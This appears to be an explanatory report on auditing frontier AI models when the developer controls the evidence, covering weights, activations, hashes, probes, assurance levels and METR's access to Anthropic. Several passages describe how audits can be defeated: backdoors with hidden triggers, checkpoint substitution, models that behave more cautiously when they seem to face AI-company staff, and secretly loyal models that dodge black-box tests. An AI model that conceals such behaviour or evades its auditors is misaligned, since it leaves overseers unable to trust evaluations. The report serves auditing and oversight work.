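# Auditing frontier AI models when the developer controls the evidence

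## What auditors inspect and who produces it

In an audit of a frontier AI model, people outside the company that built it check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under its definition of auditing, auditors also evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, and they have "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both tasks.

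The audited company holds most of the non-public information. A financial auditor who doubts a bank balance can check it with the bank, but an auditor of an AI model seldom has a third party to ask. The developer (the company that built the model) trains it on computers it owns or rents, stores the results and decides what to share. Most outside evaluations today avoid this problem by staying shallow. Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluations rely on black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs.

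According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, deeper audits may also require the model's weights, the company's internal evaluations, its incident reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can leave an auditor as stuck as having none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

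### The artifacts

The general word for anything the developer hands over for inspection is *artifact*. The main kinds make sense only with a rough picture of how a language model works. The model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and at the end assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Each layer does roughly this:

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*h*, *W*)

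Here *h* is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, *W* is the layer's share of the weights, and *h*′ is the list that goes on to the next layer. The *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers, the *h*'s, which differ for every input. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. *Outputs* are the model's answers. *Logs* are the records that the developer's software keeps as it runs, such as which version of the model answered a request and whether a safety filter stepped in. *Training records* cover the data, code, settings and measurements from training.

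| Artifact | Who produces it | Who stores it | What an auditor infers from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training | The developer, often on rented servers | What the model would compute on any input, including inputs nobody has tried |
| Checkpoints | The developer, at intervals during training | The developer, which also decides which to delete | When an ability or a fault first appeared |
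| Activations | Whoever runs the model, usually the developer | Often nobody, unless someone switches recording on | What information the model used on the way to an answer |
| Outputs | Whoever runs the model, in reply to a user or auditor | The developer, and the auditor for the auditor's own tests | How the model behaves on the inputs tried |
| Logs | The developer's software | The developer | How people used the model, and what staff did when something went wrong |
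| Training records | The developer's engineers and software | The developer | What went into the model, and what staff knew about it |

An auditor can check some of these against others. Given the weights, code and input, the auditor can recompute the activations and should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. The same is true of outputs if the auditor holds the randomness in word choice fixed. The auditor could in principle recompute the weights from the training data, code and settings, but this would mean repeating a training run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks or months. The auditor can't recompute logs from the other items, so can't use those items to restore a line that someone has removed.

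Auditors want more than outputs partly because outputs may not reveal a *backdoor*. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, the *trigger*. Suppose a model writes sound code unless a request contains one odd phrase, the trigger, in which case it adds a security hole. An auditor who never types that phrase will see only sound code.

Auditors can look inside a model with a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a single property from the model's activations. To build one that tells French from English, an auditor runs a thousand sentences of each through the model, records the activations *h* at one layer, and searches for numbers *w* and *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for French and negative for English. The same formula then classifies new sentences. A probe for deceptive answers is built the same way, with lies and honest answers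 as the examples. Its result describes the activations it was given, which may differ from those the public version of the model computes.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one digit in a file of weights produces a very different hash. If an auditor records the hash in March and gets the same one in June, the auditor knows that the file hasn't changed, but not whether it was the right file in March.

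The *trust boundary* separates what an auditor checks from what the auditor takes on trust. An auditor who receives safety scores and averages them has checked the average but trusted the scores. If the auditor reruns the tests, the scores are checked too, but the auditor still trusts that the tested model is the one customers use.

### From the developer's servers to the auditor's screen

Suppose an auditor wants to run a probe for deceptive answers on 500 prompts, and the developer will not let the weights leave its premises. The developer agrees to supply activations. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, a prompt of a thousand word fragments yields about 655 million numbers. For 500 prompts, at two bytes a number, that is some 650 gigabytes. So even a wholly cooperative developer is likely to send a selection. The activations then pass through these stages:

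1. The auditor sends the prompts. Staff at the developer can read them and work out what the auditor is looking for, and they may ask to drop some, say because they touch on an unreleased product. This is a point of selection.
2. An engineer loads a checkpoint. It should hold the weights that customers use, but it could be last month's, or a version prepared specially for testing. Here someone can replace the whole model.
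3. The engineer runs the model inside other software, with standing instructions, filters and numerical settings. Any difference from the public service can change the activations.
4. Recording software saves certain layers and certain positions in the text. The developer usually selects which.
5. The file sits on the developer's disk for an hour or a month. Anyone with permission to write to that disk can change or replace it.
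6. A lawyer or security officer removes material that the company regards as secret, which is selection again.
7. The file travels to the auditor. A fault or an intruder can change it on the way.
8. The auditor opens it. If this happens on the developer's premises with the developer's viewing tool, the picture on the screen is one more artifact, open to change, selection and replacement like the rest.

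A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after someone computes the hash. Publishing it at stage 5 lets the auditor detect any later change, although a legitimate redaction at stage 6 breaks the match just as a forgery would. The hash can't reveal tampering during the first four stages because there is no finished file to hash yet. A substitution at stage 2 is particularly hard to detect because it produces an intact and internally consistent set of activations from the wrong model.

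### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-documented case of a product that passed inspection by detecting when it was being tested comes from the car industry. To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence itself, including results from a published test procedure and a description of every device that can alter how the emission controls work. In the statement of facts attached to its January 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that it had obtained certificates for cars with software that detected the test.

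In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, and its supervisors realised that they could not build one that met the new limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough buyers. The official test was a fixed sequence of driving on rollers in a laboratory, so engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The emission controls worked in full during a test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. When some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006, a supervisor decided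 to carry on and told the meeting, in effect, not to get caught.

By 2012, hardware was failing in some of the Volkswagen cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads. They made the software better at recognizing tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during routine maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

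A measurement outside the official procedure exposed the scheme. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests of three diesel cars. Two of them, both from the Volkswagen group, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, repeatedly asked for an explanation. For over 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen attributed the emissions to innocent technical causes. In March 2015, staff of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, falsely assured the board that their 3.0-litre diesels did not have the same problem. The board relied on that assurance to approve the 2016 models about a day later.

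On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told the board that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted this two weeks later. Around the same time, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. The scheme covered roughly 590,000 cars in the United States. Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025) reported that the company had paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation. The four convictions could still be appealed at the time.

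### Meta's Ad Library in Japan

Meta's Ad Library is a database where anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators who were upset by the number of scams used it to judge how well Meta was dealing with them. Nobody at Meta needed to falsify a measurement in what followed, which Reuters reported from internal Meta documents (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing so universally would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue.

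Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to search the ad library for fraudulent advertisements. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". They found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort, and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator praised the decline. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries, with lists of keywords that regulators there might try.

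Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements is not misleading, because deletion takes them off the platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Deletion does remove each advertisement, but the regulators were treating their search results as a sample. If there were 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' searches reached 200, deleting those 200 would cut the true number by 2 percent and the observed number to zero. The fall in user reports would be better evidence because it does not depend on the searches, though that figure also comes from Meta.

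*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) treats the episode as an audit that the company could manipulate because it saw what the inspectors were asking. An AI developer that reads the auditor's prompts at stage 1 is in the same position. Scrutiny of Meta's scam advertising continues on other grounds. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued on 3 December, concerns the company's risk assessment and protective measures.

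### Deception, carelessness and error

Both cases involved intent, but an auditor can be misled in the same way without anyone intending it. Suppose the activations came from last month's checkpoint. An engineer may have chosen it because the current one does worse on the probe, or may have exported whichever checkpoint was available without checking that it was current, or a script may have mislabelled the file without anyone noticing. The auditor sees the same numbers in all three cases. Godinot and colleagues write of providers manipulating audits "intentionally or inadvertently", and they cite milder incidents from research on online platforms. In one, an algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook. In another, errors in shared data undermined published academic work.

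A check that compares the file with the model customers use will catch all three. Intent matters when a check covers only part of the material. If an auditor inspects 50 files out of 1,000 at random, and 100 of the 1,000 are mislabeled, the chance of missing every mislabeled file is about half a percent. But a deceiver may need to alter only one file, which the same inspection would miss 95% of the time. If the deceiver also learns which 50 files the auditor will open, they can alter one of the others and the inspection will not catch it. Brundage and colleagues propose a set of assurance levels for audits, and partly for this reason, only the highest is meant to rule out material deception by the company.

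The auditor's response to a fault should also depend on whether it was deliberate. For an honest mistake, the auditor should get a corrected file and perhaps check the script. If someone substituted the file deliberately, the auditor has reason to doubt everything else the same people produced, including files that passed.

### A deceptive company and a deceptive model

The model itself could also deceive auditors. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, Krywko writes, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning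 that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

A model that behaves better under test resembles Volkswagen's software, except that nobody at the developer need have intended the behavior or even know of it. The developer may therefore pass on misleading results in good faith. In that case the developer and the auditor want the same thing, and the natural remedy is to examine the model's activations, where a probe might detect what the outputs don't show. This remedy is much weaker against a deceptive company, because the company supplies the activations. The tools for catching a deceptive model mostly assume that the weights and activations are genuine, and when the developer controls the evidence, the harder question is whether an auditor can verify that assumption.

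No frontier developer has been shown to have altered weights or activations for an audit. The incidents that Godinot and colleagues list come from online platforms. Volkswagen and Meta are examples of what companies have done under inspection when a lot of money depended on the result. The lack of known cases among frontier developers is weak reassurance, because most outside evaluations are still limited to black-box access and few auditors have received any weights or activations that a developer could have altered.

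## Deciding what the audit must be able to rule out

An auditor can't check whether a model "is safe" until someone specifies the model, the harm, and the conditions. A checkable claim might be that the model that answered customers' requests between 1 March and 1 June wrote working malicious software for fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the requests in the auditor's test set. The auditor would need records of which model was in service on those dates and someone to run the software to see whether it works. The auditor would also know in advance how many working malicious programs would prove the claim false.

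Companies sometimes do part of this work themselves. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks a general assurance into separate claims. One rests on experience with earlier models and on the incentives in training. Another rests on an alignment assessment, which looks for dangerous goals in the model. A further claim is that the model was unable to undermine that assessment, since good results would mean little if it could. An outside auditor needs a matching claim that the company was unable to undermine the audit.

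### What the developer could do

In security engineering, a threat model describes who might attack a system and with what means. An auditor can draw one up by asking when the developer could act, what it could change, and what it knows about the audit method.

Which checks can work depends on when the tampering happens. A hash recorded a month before the inspection will expose a model swapped the night before, but not a fault planted during training, because every later copy of the weights contains it. If the developer retrains the model or loosens a filter after the audit, the finding no longer describes the current product. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that the most likely way to corrupt a model is to poison its training data, either in the first long training run or in the later stages that shape its behaviour. They consider attacks on the company by states, insiders,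 misaligned AI agents and terrorists, but an auditor must also consider tampering by the company and its leaders.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compare two ways a developer could manipulate small predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants: editing a finished model, or training many reasonable models and keeping the one that gives the answer it wants. They assume the developer avoids outright lies in its documents but otherwise chooses in its own favour. By their analysis, an auditor can't detect either kind of manipulation from documents and black-box tests. With the training data and code, the auditor can detect editing, because running the code produces the unedited model, but not selection, because the chosen model does follow from the disclosed code and data. To detect selection, the auditor needs a plan of the search that the developer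 filed before starting it.

Chou and colleagues based this argument on what each disclosure contains and did not test it on working auditors. But it probably also applies to frontier models. A frontier developer can't afford to train dozens of models from scratch, but it can choose among many checkpoints and variants, and the rejected ones need not appear in anything the auditor receives.

The most pessimistic assumption is that the developer knows every test question. Godinot and colleagues also assume that it may alter any answer it returns. A guarantee proved under these assumptions also holds against any weaker form of cheating. For most audits, it is more practical for the auditor to assume that the developer knows the general method, since evaluators publish their methods, and to keep secret only what is easy to change, such as which prompts or files are randomly selected.

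Volkswagen had all three advantages. The road tests exposed the company even though they removed only one of them, its knowledge of the test procedure.

### Taking a part for the whole

An audit can also go wrong when the developer is honest and every individual finding is true. Brundage and colleagues use *abstraction error* to mean treating one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, as enough to judge the whole, and they describe four ways it happens.

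An auditor may examine the flagship model and treat it as typical, although the company also runs research models, previews for partners and versions built for single customers. The company may also change the product without changing the weights, by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or routing some requests to another model. Combining safe parts may produce an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the job into many small calls. A company may also guard its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief can run stolen weights without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

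Their remedy is to audit the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is expensive, and few auditors could do it now. They also recommend a cheaper, partial remedy: the auditor lists the assumptions that must hold for the part examined to represent the rest.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much must still be taken on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, run from limited to very high assurance. They describe their own cost estimates as highly uncertain.

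| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; written statements from the company; key staff | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some red-teaming; interviews and review of documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | A partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; safety and incident records; staff from several departments | Rerunning some of the company's own evaluations; longer red-teaming; statistical checks that the audited model is the deployed one |
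| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; compute accounting, meaning a tally of what the company's chips were used for | Direct checks on every material part of the company's safety argument; extensive continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Short-notice inspections; hardware attestation, in which chips sign reports of the code they loaded; monitoring designed to catch active deception |

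At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find some honest errors and confirm that the company has made a serious effort to comply, but it is unlikely to uncover fraud. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic sabotage report, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits of this kind.

An AAL-2 auditor relies on evidence gathered directly, and can expose negligence, weak security and gaps between policy and practice. The auditor still assumes that the areas sampled resemble the rest and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving the audit, so the audit can miss long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to catch a company that reports only its favourable results. But the analysis by Chou and colleagues suggests that if the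 company chose the model because it did well on certain tests, an auditor who reruns those tests will get the same good results.

At AAL-3, the auditors can examine all of the company's activities by default. They should detect most concealment, including large secret training runs, if the compute accounting is good enough. They assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Someone who has compromised the monitoring equipment could still defeat them.

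AAL-4 assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and they call the assurance "treaty-grade". Even at this level, they say, the auditor can't rule out a wholly new method of evasion, chips tampered with before delivery, or unknown flaws in the cryptography.

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One reason is that it is hard to prove *completeness*, meaning that the auditor received everything material. For example, it is hard to prove that no employee has carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

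Later work has brought AAL-3 somewhat closer. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors, who work inside the company as bank and nuclear inspectors do, as a low-tech way to monitor continuously. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that chief executives of frontier companies have since committed to hosting them. It recommends starting now, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. But AAL-3 covers everything, while the paper's proposed minimum covers three areas: model alignment, monitoring of the AI agents a company uses internally, and those agents' permissions and security controls.

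There has been less progress on the obstacles to AAL-4. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compliance with rules and treaties, repeats the conclusion that the highest levels are not yet feasible. It rates physical inspection of data centres, one part of AAL-4, as deployable today, though inspections take a lot of labour and can't run continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world instead of individual chips. This would produce raw evidence of how the company used its computers, but someone would still have to check whether that use was permitted.

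A treaty inspector also needs a measurement that both sides accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Their warheads differed, and in such cases inspectors can rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. Nobody has a comparable measurement for harmful tendencies in a model, and researchers don't yet agree that the tools for reading a model's internals give conclusive evidence.

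### One claim, worded four ways

One claim an audit might test is that a model has no hidden loyalty to its maker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, or *principal*, could be an executive at an AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk, partly because a chief executive could direct AI systems to build the loyalty into their successors without any other human knowing.

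*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, adds the condition that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, the model had no secret loyalty in the stricter sense, yet a test of its behaviour would give the same result whether or not anyone intended it. The auditor should therefore test for the effect and treat intention as a separate claim that needs records and interviews.

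"Maker" also needs a definition, such as the company plus a list of its executives and large shareholders. The auditor can then write pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the maker or a comparable rival stands to gain. If the model shows no favouritism in 300 independent pairs, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate of favouritism is below 1% in scenarios of that kind, because a model with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This result doesn't rule out a loyalty triggered only by a password that appears in none of the 300 pairs.

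This claim is easier to test because it specifies the principal to whom the model might be loyal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried five fixed questioning techniques on models with a planted loyalty. None exposed the loyalty until the auditor knew the principal, and even then the best success rate was 17%.

The four levels would permit wordings roughly like these:

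| Level | What the auditor could sign |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | In six weeks of black-box tests, we found no scenario in which the model favoured the company or the people on our list over comparable rivals. The company states that nobody trained it to do so. We did not verify that statement. |
| AAL-2 | Over five months we also reran some of the company's own loyalty tests, read samples of training data and logs, interviewed staff, and found statistical evidence that customers use the model we tested. We found no sign of a loyalty. We assume that what we did not sample is similar and that the company is not deceiving us. |
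| AAL-3 | With white-box access to all models and continuous sight of all major training runs, we found no training step or internal mechanism that favours the company. We assume that our monitoring worked and that at least one of us is honest and competent. |
| AAL-4 | Hardware attestation and cryptographic logs account for all training above an agreed size. We found no training towards a loyalty, even allowing for determined attempts to hide it. We cannot exclude compromised chips or a new method of evasion. |

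The AAL-2 wording has a serious weakness for this claim. If the company's leaders planted the loyalty, they are deceiving the auditor, so assuming they aren't means assuming most of the conclusion. The wording is more useful against a lone engineer or an outside intruder, whose work the company would want to discover.

The higher levels can also miss a loyalty. Adding one to a finished model can take far less computing than training the model did, so it may fall below a size threshold chosen to catch major runs. Even with greater access, the auditor may still lack a tool that can recognise a narrow loyalty in the weights.

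### Whether to assume deception everywhere

Demanding AAL-4 for every claim, as a precaution against deception, would be expensive and would delay model releases. A single year of high-assurance auditing would cost $3 million, enough to pay for five to ten AAL-1 audits, which might find more of the ordinary mistakes that honest companies make. Nobody can carry out an AAL-4 audit yet, so requiring one before each release would stop all releases.

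Companies may also stop cooperating. Outside assessment still depends heavily on their goodwill. The audits that Brundage and colleagues envisage are collaborative and give the company time to fix problems before publication. Staff who feel like suspects are likely to answer through lawyers. That would hurt auditors because, as Chiodo argued, they need access to people above all.

But an auditor can also be too close to the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. California's regulator, for example, approved Audi's diesels after relying on a false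 assurance.

An auditor can distrust a company without being hostile to it. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, then work with them to repair the holes. Some checks against deception take little work if the auditor plans them early, such as recording a hash before announcing the tests or choosing files at random. If the auditor applies these checks to every company, no company has reason to take offence.

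Auditors should choose the assumption separately for each claim, based on what the developer would gain from a false answer and how easily it could produce one. An auditor can reasonably accept AAL-2 evidence that staff followed the release checklist. When the question is whether the model is loyal to the company's own leaders, AAL-2 evidence supports only a conclusion that depends on those leaders being honest, and the auditor should state that condition in the same sentence as the finding.

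## Negotiating access and the right to publish

An auditor's contract with the developer usually determines what the auditor of a frontier model may see and publish. Early contracts allowed very little. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and could not share its findings outside the companies. It also says that nobody should call this work an audit. In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR published its conclusions but had to omit most of the evidence it had found most informative.

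### Four kinds of access

The usual argument for giving auditors more than a model's outputs comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a few documents. Some companies wanted to keep access that limited. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

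With *black-box access*, an auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding one bad answer. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such tests are unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures outside the usual test sets. The auditor also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. When a dangerous request gets no answer, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked it. The developer chooses which version of the model the auditor tests and which filters are applied. If it knows the test questions, it can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying fault.

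*Grey-box access* adds some of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. These probabilities can save a lot of sampling. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely the answer is without ever drawing it, by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments. For three fragments with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the product is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The figure covers only that exact wording. It also comes from the developer's computers, and the developer chooses which internals to expose and how coarsely to round them.

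*White-box access* covers everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, so auditors can follow them towards an input that makes the model fail, where a black-box auditor would have to guess. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. If it becomes good at a dangerous task after a handful of examples, it probably already had the ability. But the developer still chooses which weights to share, so auditors may end up studying last month's checkpoint when nobody uses it any more. The weights also don't include the filters, tools and instructions that surround the model in service.

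Casper and colleagues also describe *de facto white-box access*, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy the weights. In their comparison, it permits every white-box technique they list except copying. That exception is important to an auditor who doubts the developer, because an auditor without a copy to run on their own computers gets every number from a machine that the developer controls.

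*Outside-the-box access* means information about how the developer made the model and how people use it: code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. It lets an auditor trace a fault to the data that caused it, or aim new tests at a weakness that the developer's engineers had already noticed. The auditor can't test the model with this access alone. It also gives the developer the most room to be selective, because the developer chooses which documents to share and the auditor can't reconstruct a missing one, although staff may mention that it exists.

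This comparison concerns which techniques each kind of access makes possible. How many more faults auditors find with them is a separate question.

### Three levels for the European code

Two years later Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, turned the argument into a scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They argue that evaluators need information about the model and time as well as access to it. Evaluators have often been short of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest period in the scale is more than 20 business days.

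| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

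The last column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the code's three standards, but expect the match may change. If they are right, a company can satisfy the lowest standard with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues called insufficient for a rigorous audit.

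The scale grades what an evaluator receives, while the assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4 grade how much the auditor must still take on trust. A high grade on one doesn't guarantee a high grade on the other; for example, an evaluator could have AL3 access to the wrong model.

Real arrangements combine features from more than one row. To assess how far Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with AI research, METR (2026) had ten business days of black-box access, in which it could send requests to the model through an API (the connection that outside software uses to reach a model) and read the model's written reasoning. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed one employee. It based its assessment mainly on this material and supplemented it with its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final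 text.

Even government evaluators can lack the time or access they need to reach a conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. It adds that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

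METR worked with Anthropic on several different terms in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, assesses Anthropic's argument that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

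In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even an auditor who sees only the company's own report may learn something important from the unpublished parts.

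Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

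The first large result of close access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

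METR based this assessment on records and interviews. It had separately tested an early snapshot of one of the models through an API for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. In that evaluation, METR (2026) refers readers to the longer assessment for a broader understanding "based on much more internal information". The black-box tests and outside-the-box evidence supplemented each other, but METR could combine them only because it had negotiated access to both.

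METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Anthropic had no control over this conclusion but could redact any non-public information, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

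Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, although it could have vetoed the whole publication. It removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, even though it had no say over the conclusions. This is probably because the October review discussed an argument that Anthropic had already written up, while the November assessment drew on training metrics and unreleased models. An auditor with deeper access sees more material that the company will want to redact, so that access doesn't automatically give the public more to check.

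METR's access exposed one difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its evaluators. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two in the unpublished version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. The public wording was consistent with that estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

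### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's first arrangements, in November, were narrower. They covered four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which builds tools for reading models' internals.

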